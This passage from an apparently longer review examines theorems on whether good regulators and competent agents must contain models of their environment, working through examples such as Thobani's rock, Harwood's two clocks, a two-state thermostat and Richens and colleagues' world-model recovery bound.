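### The rock and the waves

Thobani adapted this example from a debate about computation in which David Chalmers asked whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. The example needs an object with two parts, a clock that is in a different state at every moment and a mark that records the exosystem's starting state and never changes afterwards.

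A radioactive rock lies on a beach where a wave arrives every hour, alternately high and low. The rock's radiation changes predictably, so it can serve as a clock. If the first wave is high, it flings the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock's location then records whether the first wave was high or low, and later waves change neither its location nor its clock.

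| Hour | Wave, if the first is high | Rock | Wave, if the first is low | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | Beach, even | Low | Seabed, even |
| 1 | Low | Beach, odd | High | Seabed, odd |
| 2 | High | Beach, even | Low | Seabed, even |
| 3 | Low | Beach, odd | High | Seabed, odd |

The rock's states fall into two groups according to the wave that accompanies them. "Beach, even" and "seabed, odd" always occur with a high wave, so they form one group. "Beach, odd" and "seabed, even" form the other. The rock switches between the groups as the waves alternate. It does so by itself, and each kind of wave goes with exactly one group. The rock therefore contains a model of the waves by Wonham's criteria, even with the added condition.

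The same recipe works for any deterministic exosystem. The mark shows where the exosystem started and the clock shows how many steps it has taken since, so together they determine its present state.

Perhaps the rock really is a model, since somebody could use it to predict the waves. Thobani replied that this person would have to identify the rock's group without looking at the sea. The clock never repeats a state, so a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long. This reply fails for his own example, because someone with a Geiger counter could work out how many hours have passed and check whether the number is even, without a list. The reply works much better for complicated exosystems. Suppose the mark recorded this morning's weather. To get tomorrow's weather from the mark and the clock, an observer would have to calculate how the atmosphere changes over a day. The forecast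 would then come from that calculation, and the rock would supply only the starting point and the time.

### What Thobani thinks is missing

Thobani also objected that the rock does nothing with its supposed model. He proposed that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. A one-to-one map shows only that someone who knew the map could make predictions. The map matters only if it helps explain why the agent succeeds at its task. Whether something is a model then depends partly on who uses it, so the rock could be a model for the person with the Geiger counter but not for itself.

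Thobani was less strict about whether a model must be able to run offline, cut off from the thing it models. A controller with error feedback is never completely cut off, because any error would bring in outside information. He thought a weaker degree of independence might be enough. Some cognitive scientists reject his emphasis on representation. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, for example, take the good regulator theorem to mean that a controller's dynamics, including its actions over time, are the model. Thobani answered that they would need another way to avoid triviality.

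The controllers in the heated room nearly meet Thobani's standard. The oscillator's internal wave supplies the next correction before any error appears, which is at least similar to a usable prediction.

This example counts against Thobani's strongest conclusion, that the two principles provide no evidence that internal models are necessary. He showed that a controller can contain a model, as Wonham defined it, without containing a usable one. But a controller that meets all the theorem's conditions may have useful properties that the definition omits. Finding out whether it does requires testing the counterexamples against the conditions as well as the definition.

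### Harwood's two clocks

Harwood was more favourable to the principle. He thought that the linear version describes useful regulators, and he preferred Wonham's notion of a model to Conant and Ashby's because it covers how the environment changes. His seven objections are about using the general version as a selection theorem for agents:

1. It assumes that the controller runs by itself in the target states.
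2. It doesn't require a causal link between the world and the model.
3. Its conditions are too easy to satisfy, as Thobani's rock suggests.
4. The model covers only the target states.
5. The theorem has no notion of optimisation, meaning movement from bad states to good ones.
6. It leaves out randomness.
7. It doesn't require the controller to act on anything.

For the second objection, Harwood imagined clock A in Aberystwyth and clock B in Brighton, both showing the correct time. Each clock runs by itself and their states correspond one-to-one, so each is a model of the other. If somebody moves B's hands or throws a hammer at it, A does not change. Harwood concluded that this kind of modelling is "purely correlational", and that it has to be, because a controller that runs by itself can't respond to the environment.

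If he is right, it is a mistake to say, as is common, that the internal model principle is structural and the good regulator theorem merely correlational. In one respect, the contrast would even be backwards. Conant and Ashby's regulator chooses its action in response to the system's state, so changing the state can change the action.

### Clocks that start out of phase

Suppose each clock shows only the hour, from 1 to 12. The pair has 144 possible states, and the clocks agree in 12 of them. Both advance by one each hour, so the difference between them never changes. Wonham's internal stability condition, which he wrote that he assumed "crucially", requires the system to reach the attractor from every initial state. The clocks never reach agreement from the other 132 states, so they fail the condition.

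Harwood's summary in *The Internal Model Principle* leaves this condition out. It requires only that the system stay in a set of good states, not that it get there from elsewhere, and the proof needs no more than that. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, a post about a textbook version of the theorem, also proves the result without an attractor. The clocks therefore satisfy every condition the proof uses, and the isomorphism between them is real, but they do not satisfy Wonham's full description of a regulator.

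The missing condition supplies much of the causal link that Harwood wanted. Moving B's hands puts the two clocks into a different joint state. If every joint state leads back to agreement, A must eventually match B again. If B didn't affect A, A's later readings would be the same wherever B's hands had been, and they could match B's only if B also ended up in the same state every time. The condition therefore excludes any two systems that don't interact, unless the environment eventually settles into a single state or the controller's states don't distinguish between the environment's.

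*Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* includes an example that passes. A target moves around a ring of squares, one square per step. A pursuer stands still until the target reaches its square, then moves with it. With 12 squares, this is equivalent to giving clock A a mechanism that stops it whenever it disagrees with B. If someone moves B's hands, A waits up to 11 hours, then runs in step with B again.

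To correct an error, a system needs different joint states that merge, meaning that they lead to the same next state. Ordinary clocks have no such states. Every trajectory of a finite system without merging returns to its starting point, so it can't end up in a smaller set. In the counter from the previous section, states do merge: controller states 3 and 0 both lead to 1 when the disturbance is 0. In a comment under *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood called such merging "a little weird" and was inclined to treat the two controller states as one. That would be a mistake for the counter, because 3 and 0 go with different disturbances once the error is gone.

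A defender of the clock example could restrict the possible states to the 12 in which the clocks agree. Every trajectory would then lie in the attractor, but only because the example would no longer include any errors. Wonham's condition covers somebody moving B's hands, but not a hammer blow that makes B run slow, because the blow changes the exosystem's rule.

### The rock fails too, but the video picture passes

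In Thobani's story, the count of hours begins when the first wave strikes, so it is always even then. If the rock's internal clock could instead start in either phase, a high wave might leave the rock on the beach with an odd count. An hour later the count is even and the wave is low, so "beach, even" goes with a low wave, although the table pairs it with a high one. Neither the rock's location nor its clock ever corrects the mismatch. Of the four combinations of first wave and starting phase, two give the pairing in the table and two give the reverse. The rock therefore fails the attractor condition, as the clocks do.

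If the internal clock can start in either phase, an observer can't tell from its present reading how long ago the first wave struck. Counting from the first wave, so that the count always starts at even, doesn't solve this, because the observer would still need a separate record of when that wave struck, and the rock doesn't contain one.

Thobani's version of internal stability requires that the exosystem's state determine the states of the controller and the plant, but not that the system reach this arrangement from every starting state. However, he claimed only that the rock meets Wonham's criteria for a model, which is correct. Harwood further claimed that the rock meets the theorem's assumptions, which is false if those assumptions include the global attractor.

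The video picture of a clock does meet them, because whatever the screen shows at first, the next picture matches the clock. So the attractor condition excludes disconnected systems, such as the rock, but allows passive followers, such as the screen. Thobani's extra condition, that the exosystem must not affect the controller during perfect regulation, excludes the screen but allows the rock. The clock that stops when it is wrong satisfies both conditions, because it responds to B only when the two clocks disagree. It isn't absurd to call this clock a model of B, since someone in Aberystwyth could use it to tell the time in Brighton. But it doesn't control anything, so Harwood's seventh objection still applies to the general version.

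### The linear theorem excludes both kinds of case

In the heated room, the equivalent of a disconnected clock is an oscillator that produces u = −sin 2t and isn't connected to the thermometer. If the disturbance is sin 2t and the heater's strength, b, is 1, the heater cancels the disturbance and the error is zero. If the disturbance shifts by half a cycle, the heater adds to it, and the temperature oscillates with an amplitude of 0.89, twice what it would be without control.

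This controller fails two of Francis and Wonham's conditions. Loop stability requires the effects of the controller's starting state to die out, but the disconnected oscillator keeps its phase forever. The controller also fails structural stability, because at b = 1.1 it leaves the same error as the feedforward rule u = −d, a passive follower.

A controller that receives the error adjusts its copy when the disturbance changes. Suppose the integral controller is holding the room steady against a disturbance of 1, with b = 1 and z = 1. The sun comes out and the disturbance jumps to 2. The room becomes up to 0.55 degrees too warm, and this error drives z upwards. After ten units of time, the error is less than 0.01 and z is close to 2. Because the loop is stable, it is guaranteed to recover like this from any change in the height or timing of the signals that the exosystem can generate.

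So Harwood's description of the model as purely correlational fits the isomorphism in the general version but not the linear theorem. The table below shows how far each of his objections applies to each result.

| Objection | Good regulator theorem | Linear principle | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller runs by itself | No | Only at zero error | Yes |
| 2. No causal link | Only if the action is constant | No | Only without the attractor condition |
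| 3. Too easy to satisfy | Yes | Partly, since a copy of a constant is trivial | Yes, since passive followers qualify |
| 4. Only target states | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. No optimisation | Partly, since only the optimum counts | Partly, since the error must shrink | Mostly, although the system must reach the target |
| 6. No randomness | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7. No action required | No, although the action may not matter | No | Yes |

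### Only the target states, and no degrees of success

The fourth objection still applies to both versions of the internal model principle. The exosystem can be in any of its states while the error is zero, so the controller's copy covers all of them. But the copy doesn't cover what happens away from the target. Harwood compared this with having a detailed model of a utopia, which might help someone to live there but not to reach it. He expected successful agents to model bad states too, because they have to steer out of them. That isn't always necessary, since the integral controller in the heated room example corrects a cold room without any model of how the room responds to heat.

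The theorem also doesn't involve planning. A planner compares the likely results of several possible actions before choosing one. The oscillator computes a single heater setting from its internal state, without comparing alternatives. Wentworth's agent-like structure problem requires a search process as well as a world model, and none of the theorem's conditions or conclusions concerns search.

Success in the theorem is all or nothing. A heater that keeps the room within a hundredth of a degree of its target fails the requirement of exact regulation, just as a heater that never turns on does. A selection theorem for agents would need a scale of performance, so that it could relate how well a system does to how much structure it must have. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* makes the same criticism. It also claims that the theorem allows only one policy because the controller's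 rule is unique, but the rule is unique only for a given controller and only in the target states. Two controllers can follow the same rule there and still differ in how quickly they correct an error, and the theorem treats them as equally successful.

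## Virgo and colleagues: a model is an interpretation an observer can give

For Virgo and colleagues, a model is part of an observer's interpretation of a regulator, not a property of the regulator alone. With this definition, they proved a good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, not just the simplest optimal ones.

### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced the interpretation map, which assigns a belief about the outside world to each internal state of a machine. The map must be consistent, meaning that when an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one a reasoner would reach by updating the old belief on that input.

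One of their examples is a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins produced the results. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and a stored value of 0 means a 50% belief in each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and every tail halves them, so a stored value of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% belief in the first coin. But the observer could instead suppose the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and then the same stored value means a 90% belief. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the machine favours either. In their 2021 paper, they leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could favour one.

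The 2025 theorem uses a simpler kind of belief, called possibilistic, which has no probabilities and is just a set of states that the environment might be in. A set with one member represents certainty, and the set of all states represents complete ignorance. An observation can narrow a possibilistic belief only by ruling out states. If the coin machine had possibilistic beliefs about the two coins, those beliefs would never change, because either coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails.

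To state the consistency condition, write r(x) for the regulator's action in state x, and u(x, s) for its next state after a sensor reading s. Someone who knows that the environment is in a set B, takes action a and then reads s can work out that its new state is in the set

update(B, a, s) = all z′ such that, for some z in B, action a turns z into z′ and produces the reading s.

If ψ(x) is the belief that the observer assigns to state x, the map ψ is consistent when

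update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s.

The symbol ⊆ means that the new belief must include every state that is still possible, but may include others. The regulator may therefore forget what it has learned, but it must not rule out a state without evidence.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem starts from a good set G, which contains the acceptable combinations of regulator state x and environment state y. A combination may be acceptable because of the environment's state, as with a thermostat, or because of the regulator's own state, as with an animal that has to keep its body warm. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues call a regulator good if at least one regulating set exists.

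Given a regulating set, define the beliefs by

ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R.

According to the theorem, these beliefs are consistent and the regulator always "believes" it is meeting its goal. Conversely, any consistent beliefs about the environment that always imply success, and are non-empty for at least one regulator state, define a regulating set.

To prove consistency, take any y in ψ(x). The regulator's action turns y into some y′ and produces a reading s, which moves the regulator to u(x, s). The system started in R and never leaves it, so y′ belongs to ψ(u(x, s)), as consistency requires. The same steps in reverse show that consistent beliefs give a set the system never leaves. By definition, R lies inside G exactly when every believed state is acceptable, and R is non-empty exactly when some belief is non-empty.

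Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one doesn't require the regulator to be optimal or as simple as possible. Unlike Wonham's, it doesn't require the controller to run by itself in the target states or the system to reach them from every starting point. It also allows a regulator that senses only part of its environment. But it assumes a deterministic system that moves in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say the extension to random systems is not obvious.

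The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set in a different notation. If R is the largest regulating set, ψ(x) contains exactly the environment states from which a regulator in state x will succeed forever. "The regulator believes the environment is in ψ(x)" then means little more than "the regulator will succeed if the environment is in ψ(x)".

### A thermostat with two beliefs

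A thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "hot" at 24 °C or above and "mild" in between. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a hot reading turns it off, and a mild reading leaves it as it was. The good set is 19 to 25 °C.

The largest regulating set pairs "on" with temperatures from 19 to 24 °C and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 25 °C. It leaves out "on" at 25 °C, because the room would warm to 26 °C, and "off" at 19 °C, because it would cool to 18 °C. The beliefs update as follows:

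| State and belief | Reading | Still possible | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, 19–24 °C | Cold | 20 °C | On, 19–24 °C |
| On, 19–24 °C | Mild | 21–23 °C | On, 19–24 °C |
| On, 19–24 °C | Hot | 24–25 °C | Off, 20–25 °C |
| Off, 20–25 °C | Cold | 19–20 °C | On, 19–24 °C |
| Off, 20–25 °C | Mild | 21–23 °C | Off, 20–25 °C |
| Off, 20–25 °C | Hot | 24 °C | Off, 20–25 °C |

In every row, the new belief includes all the temperatures that are still possible, so the map is consistent. The thermostat also loses a lot of information. In the first row, the reading leaves 20 °C as the only possible temperature, but the next belief again covers six temperatures, because the map can assign only two beliefs to a device with two states.

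An observer could choose a smaller regulating set. If the thermostat starts in the "on" state at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, cools to 20 °C and repeats the cycle. The states in this cycle also form a regulating set, which gives the "on" state a belief of 20–23 °C and the "off" state a belief of 21–24 °C.

By the older definitions, the thermostat isn't a model of the room. Conant and Ashby's definition requires its action to be a function of the temperature, but at 22 °C it may be on or off. It also doesn't run by itself in the good set, because the readings switch it on and off.

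### Doorstops, detectives and robots

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as their example of a trivial interpretation. The doorstop has one state and therefore one belief, which is that the house is in a state in which the door will stay open. The regulating set may be complicated, since it can involve draughts and people walking past, but the belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. The detective's belief changes with each clue, so the theorem's interpretation should reflect what the detective really knows.

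Virgo and colleagues presented the theorem in October 2025 at a conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in robots and simulations. They had in mind the field's many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which look like counterexamples to the theorem. The best known are Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, some of which steer towards or away from a light simply because their sensors connect directly to their motors. Virgo and colleagues place such agents between the doorstop and the detective. The agents respond to their surroundings to some extent, and otherwise rely on how their bodies and surroundings behave. The theorem gives them more or less trivial models, so they are not counterexamples to it.

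The same account covers organisms that regulate only themselves. Suppose a lizard has to keep its body temperature within a safe range. When its body temperature is low, it might believe that sunlight is within reach, because without sunlight it would die. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that every good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment.

This removes the conflict between the theorem and the robots, but only by letting "has a model" apply to things without any varying internal state. Someone who says Braitenberg's vehicles have no model usually means that nothing inside them makes predictions, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must begin by building a model.

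Virgo and colleagues attribute the detective's richer model to how closely the detective is intertwined with the environment. Harwood's two clocks show that this can't be the whole explanation. If the good set is the 12 states in which the clocks agree, it is also a regulating set, because clocks that agree go on agreeing, and clock A counts as a good regulator. When clock A shows 3, it "believes" with certainty that clock B shows 3. Its beliefs change every hour, although neither clock affects the other. Wonham's requirement that the system recover from every starting state excluded this pair, but Virgo and colleagues require only one successful starting state.

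### Wonham's models as beliefs

In Wonham's version of the internal model principle, a map sends each environment state to a controller state. Reading the map backwards gives, for each controller state, the set of environment states that map to it. Baltieri and colleagues proved that these sets always form a consistent interpretation of the controller as performing a version of Bayesian filtering. Bayesian filtering means estimating a changing hidden state from a series of observations, and this version tracks which states are possible instead of how probable they are.

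The two-state controller that tracked whether the four-step disturbance was odd or even is a simple case. Controller state 0 stands for the belief that the disturbance is 0 or 2, and state 1 for the belief that it is 1 or 3. Each belief correctly turns into the other at every step, because the disturbance alternates between even and odd.

But in this interpretation the controller would move to the same next belief whatever it observed, because it runs by itself in the target states. To make this consistent, Baltieri and colleagues attribute to the controller a blurred version of the environment's dynamics, in which 0 can lead to either 1 or 3 and no observation helps to tell which. If the map is one-to-one, no blurring is needed, and every belief is a single state.

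The beliefs also never overlap, because each environment state goes with only one controller state. The thermostat's two beliefs do overlap, and they change only when a reading arrives. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard interpretations as the more general notion of a model, and Wonham's notion as a special case of it.

### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, discuss the difference between being a model and having one. Their example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two metal balls. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing out, which closes the steam valve. In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that works without representations. However,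 *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) argues that explanations of how the governor works implicitly acknowledge some representational content. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as inference.

Seth and colleagues accept that the governor can be described as performing inference, but they say it *is* a model of its environment from an outside observer's point of view and doesn't *have* one. They reserve "having" a model for systems, such as brains, that researchers model as predicting sensory input and reducing the prediction errors. They regard the difference as one of degree. They consider the hypothesis that a system has a model warranted if it leads to new, testable predictions.

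Virgo and colleagues say that their regulators *have* models, but they concede that "is a model" might fit Seth's usage better, because the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator.

The thermostat partly passes the test of new predictions. Suppose someone knows how the room behaves and knows the two beliefs in the table, but not how the thermostat works. If the thermostat is on and the reading is hot, the temperature is 24 or 25 °C. The belief for "on" excludes 25 °C, so the thermostat must turn off. By similar reasoning, it must turn on if it is off and the reading is cold. After a mild reading, however, both states would be consistent with the beliefs, so the person can't predict which one the thermostat will be in. The doorstop's single belief never lets them predict anything about the doorstop.

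### Does an interpretation reveal any structure?

The theorem can't show that a regulator has rich internal structure, because the model it guarantees for every good regulator may be trivial and depends on an observer's choices. The observer chooses where the regulator ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, and which regulating set to use. The observer may also attribute to the regulator beliefs about an environment that doesn't exist. For example, the observer could interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is always at 22 °C. This interpretation is also consistent, because hot and cold readings would be impossible under that belief, and the consistency condition doesn't constrain what follows an impossible reading.

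*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies when an observer can explain a system's behaviour by attributing both beliefs and a goal to it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the "intentional stance". It proves that any deterministic behaviour is the single best one for some imaginary environment and goal, because one can always choose an environment in which the slightest deviation makes success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, and they concede that their framework can't yet identify the better ones. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour in this way at all.

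Virgo and colleagues reply that an observer's choices are not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. The thermostat example supports this. If the observer narrows the good set to 21–25 °C, no regulating set exists, because the thermostat always lets the room cool to 20 °C before it turns on. No consistent beliefs about this room would let the thermostat "believe" forever that it is succeeding. Their 2021 paper gives a similar limit for probabilistic beliefs. If a finite machine can move from any state to any other on any input, every consistent interpretation assigns the same belief to all its states. A non-trivial interpretation therefore reveals something about how a machine works.

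This answers the objection that the models are arbitrary, but not the objection that they may be empty. The theorem sets no minimum for how much the beliefs must vary, though a particular task can. In the thermostat's room, no regulator could succeed with a single unchanging belief, because that belief would have to include a temperature one degree above its own highest when the heater is on, and one degree below its own lowest when the heater is off. This requirement comes from the room and the good set, and it is small. Two beliefs are enough, and in the table they differ only over whether the room could be at 19 or 25 °C.

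## Richens and others: competence across many tasks implies a recoverable model

A thermostat needs only two beliefs because it has one easy task, but an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment needs to know more about it. Several recent theorems start from this ability to pursue many goals instead of from regulation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals, we can work out from its choices alone how the environment responds to each action.

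Richens and colleagues were arguing against Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can arise from perceiving and acting without any internal representation. They did not think Conant and Ashby had answered him, because the good regulator theorem allows a regulator that takes the same action in every state.

### The setting and the error bound

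The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of all these transition probabilities with bounded error. Someone with these estimates could simulate the environment under any policy, which they could not do with only a representation of the current state.

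A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to judge which course is more likely to succeed.

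The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ is a form of regret. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem then states that the policy determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

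The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. For a transition with p = 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires a goal depth of 201 for a perfect agent, 401 for an agent with a failure rate of 50%, and 2,001 for one with a failure rate of 90%. Even a very unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its limited success extends to deep enough goals.

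### Recovering one probability

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a sticky door. A push takes it into the kitchen with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a series of goals, one for each k from 0 to 10. Each goal offers two alternatives:

- beep now, then enter the kitchen on at most k of the next ten pushes
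- flash a light now, then enter the kitchen on more than k of the next ten pushes

The robot commits itself to one alternative with its first action. Beeping and flashing are only signals, and any two different actions would do. The number of successful pushes follows the binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | Beep: at most k successes | Flash: more than k successes | Better first action |
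|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pushes, so the estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the robot would switch at k = 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The investigator repeats the process for every state, action and next state.

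An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 50%, it may beep at k = 6, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, or it may still flash at k = 7. It must flash at k = 5 and beep at k = 8, so it switches somewhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate lies between 0.55 and 0.75.

Rare events are harder to recover. If a push succeeds less than 6.7% of the time, ten failures in a row are more likely than not, so a perfect robot beeps even at k = 0. Its answers are the same whether the door opens one time in twenty or never. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons or some regret need not learn improbable transitions, even though a rare transition may matter most for safety.

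In their experiments, they tested a simpler procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 when the agent had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 when it had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover a model known to exist, not whether agents without an explicit model develop one.

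### Agents that pursue only one-step goals

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no limit on any single transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of p.

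A one-step agent's choices still carry some information. If it pushes the door instead of pulling it when asked to reach the kitchen, pushing is at least as likely to succeed. But the investigator can't tell whether pushing has a 90% chance and pulling 80%, or pushing 9% and pulling 8%.

Long goals reveal the actual probabilities because they provide a standard of comparison, such as seven successes in ten. A lottery with known odds can also provide one. Nayebi considered bets in which the agent chooses between such a lottery and an uncertain event. Its choices across many lotteries reveal the event's probability, even if the event is only one step away. So an agent's choices can reveal a model without long-range planning if its tasks contain such comparisons.

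### The test goals reward prediction and little else

The robot in the corridor has no further decision that matters after the first beep or flash. Because the goals have no deadline, even if the robot then acted at random, it would eventually make its ten pushes, and they would succeed as often as any other agent's. Success on these goals depends on predicting the door and hardly at all on navigation skill.

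Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at such goals is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. The theorem is less circular than this objection suggests, because many ordinary decisions, including the maintenance robot's, involve bets of this kind. But the proof covers only competence at tasks that test every transition probability, so it doesn't show that competence at cooking or programming, say, requires modelling all of them.

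Richens and colleagues also assume a deterministic policy, which excludes robots that choose at random. If the robot tosses a coin to decide between beeping and flashing, then wanders at random, it succeeds with probability ½F + ½(1 − F), where F is the chance of at most k successes. This is always ½. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the robot's failure rate on these goals never exceeds 50%, although it has no information about the door.

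*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below 50%. An agent with a failure rate of 20%, for example, must favour the better alternative whenever that alternative succeeds more than 62.5% of the time, so its preferences again bracket the switching point. The coin-tossing robot shows why the 50% limit is necessary. The earlier conclusion about agents that fail 90% of the time therefore does not extend to agents that randomise.

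Cifuentes also reduced the goals that the agent must handle to those that offer only two alternative sequences of sub-goals. The number of these goals grows singly exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all possible goals grows doubly exponentially. With the smaller set, the error is of order (log n)/n, whereas the original bound shrinks as 1/√n. The paper also covers partially observable environments, although Nayebi describes that extension as limited to fully observed goals.

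### One reward, or part of the world

Harwood and colleagues asked how much an agent's policy reveals if it has only one goal, the maximisation of a reward that depends on the state. An observer starts with no idea how the environment works, treating every set of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state. By symmetry, each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. The policy therefore provides exactly

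log mⁿ = n log m

bits of information about the environment, with logarithms to base 2. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises the average.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy for one reward provides about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full model of that environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals very little of it. Harwood and colleagues regard this information as a lower limit on an "implicit world model" and make no claim about the model's form.

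Even the word "implicit" may be too strong. A policy that takes the same action in every state also gives the observer 46 bits, because it shows that this action is best everywhere. The observer gets this information only by knowing that the policy is optimal, and for which reward. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish Conant and Ashby's constant regulator from a more responsive one.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, also study partial models in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible, such as pulling a handle. The researchers use affordances to treat a large language model as a model of part of the world, explicitly accounting for its limits as a full world model. They aim to make an agent's search for good actions more efficient.

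### Low average regret and hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know when it can't see the whole state of its environment. Nayebi took up this question and also assumed less competence. The agent may randomise, and its regret need only be low on average over the histories and tests in an evaluation, so it can fail badly on some of them.

The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee even when the agent observes everything. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, deep enough goals make the error in the recovered model as small as desired, for any failure rate below 100%. In Nayebi's version, an average regret of 5% allows an average error of about five percentage points, however deep the goals are.

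When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi gives the agent a sequence of actions to carry out and asks it to bet on whether some pattern of observations will follow. The evaluation must include enough clearly likely events and enough clearly unlikely ones. Otherwise an agent that always bets "yes" could do well without predicting anything, much like a constant regulator. Nayebi's main theorem limits how often the agent can bet on the less likely side when the odds are clear. For example, if its average regret is 5% and half of the bets concern events with probabilities below 25% or above 75%, the agent can choose the less likely side in at most 15% of that half.

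To recover the probabilities themselves, an investigator also needs the agent's choices between events and lotteries. With lotteries at ten evenly spaced odds and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1%, the limit rises to 0.15.

The recovered model predicts what follows from each action, but it can't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proved this with a pair of abstract models, which a switch and a light can illustrate. Suppose the light comes on half the time whichever way the switch is set. A hidden coin might control the light while the switch does nothing, or the switch might reverse the coin's effect. Both possibilities give the same transition probabilities. But if the light is on, the other switch setting would have left it on in the first case and turned it off in the second. An agent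 could bet perfectly on every test without determining which possibility is true.

#### Modularity and convergence

Several corollaries concern how the agent organises its memory. In one, the evaluation's tests fall into separate blocks, such as weather and fuel prices. An agent with low overall regret must then keep in its memory the distinctions that matter within each block, which Nayebi calls informational modularity.

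This property is much weaker than having separate modules. A heating controller might need to remember whether frost is likely and whether fuel is cheap. It could store the four combinations as the numbers 1 to 4, in any order. This would satisfy the corollary, but the controller would have no separate part for weather or for fuel. The guarantee also weakens for rare blocks. If a block makes up 1% of the tests and the average regret is 1%, an agent could get that whole block wrong, so the corollary guarantees nothing about that block.

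Two agents with the smallest memories for the same bets must draw the same distinctions. Nayebi connects this corollary with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different AI systems converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The corollary supports a narrower claim, that the memories agree only on whether each event in the evaluation is clearly likely, clearly unlikely or too close to call. This result also depends heavily on the assumption that neither agent stores anything extra, since two agents with low regret could otherwise remember very different things.

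### The algorithmic regulator

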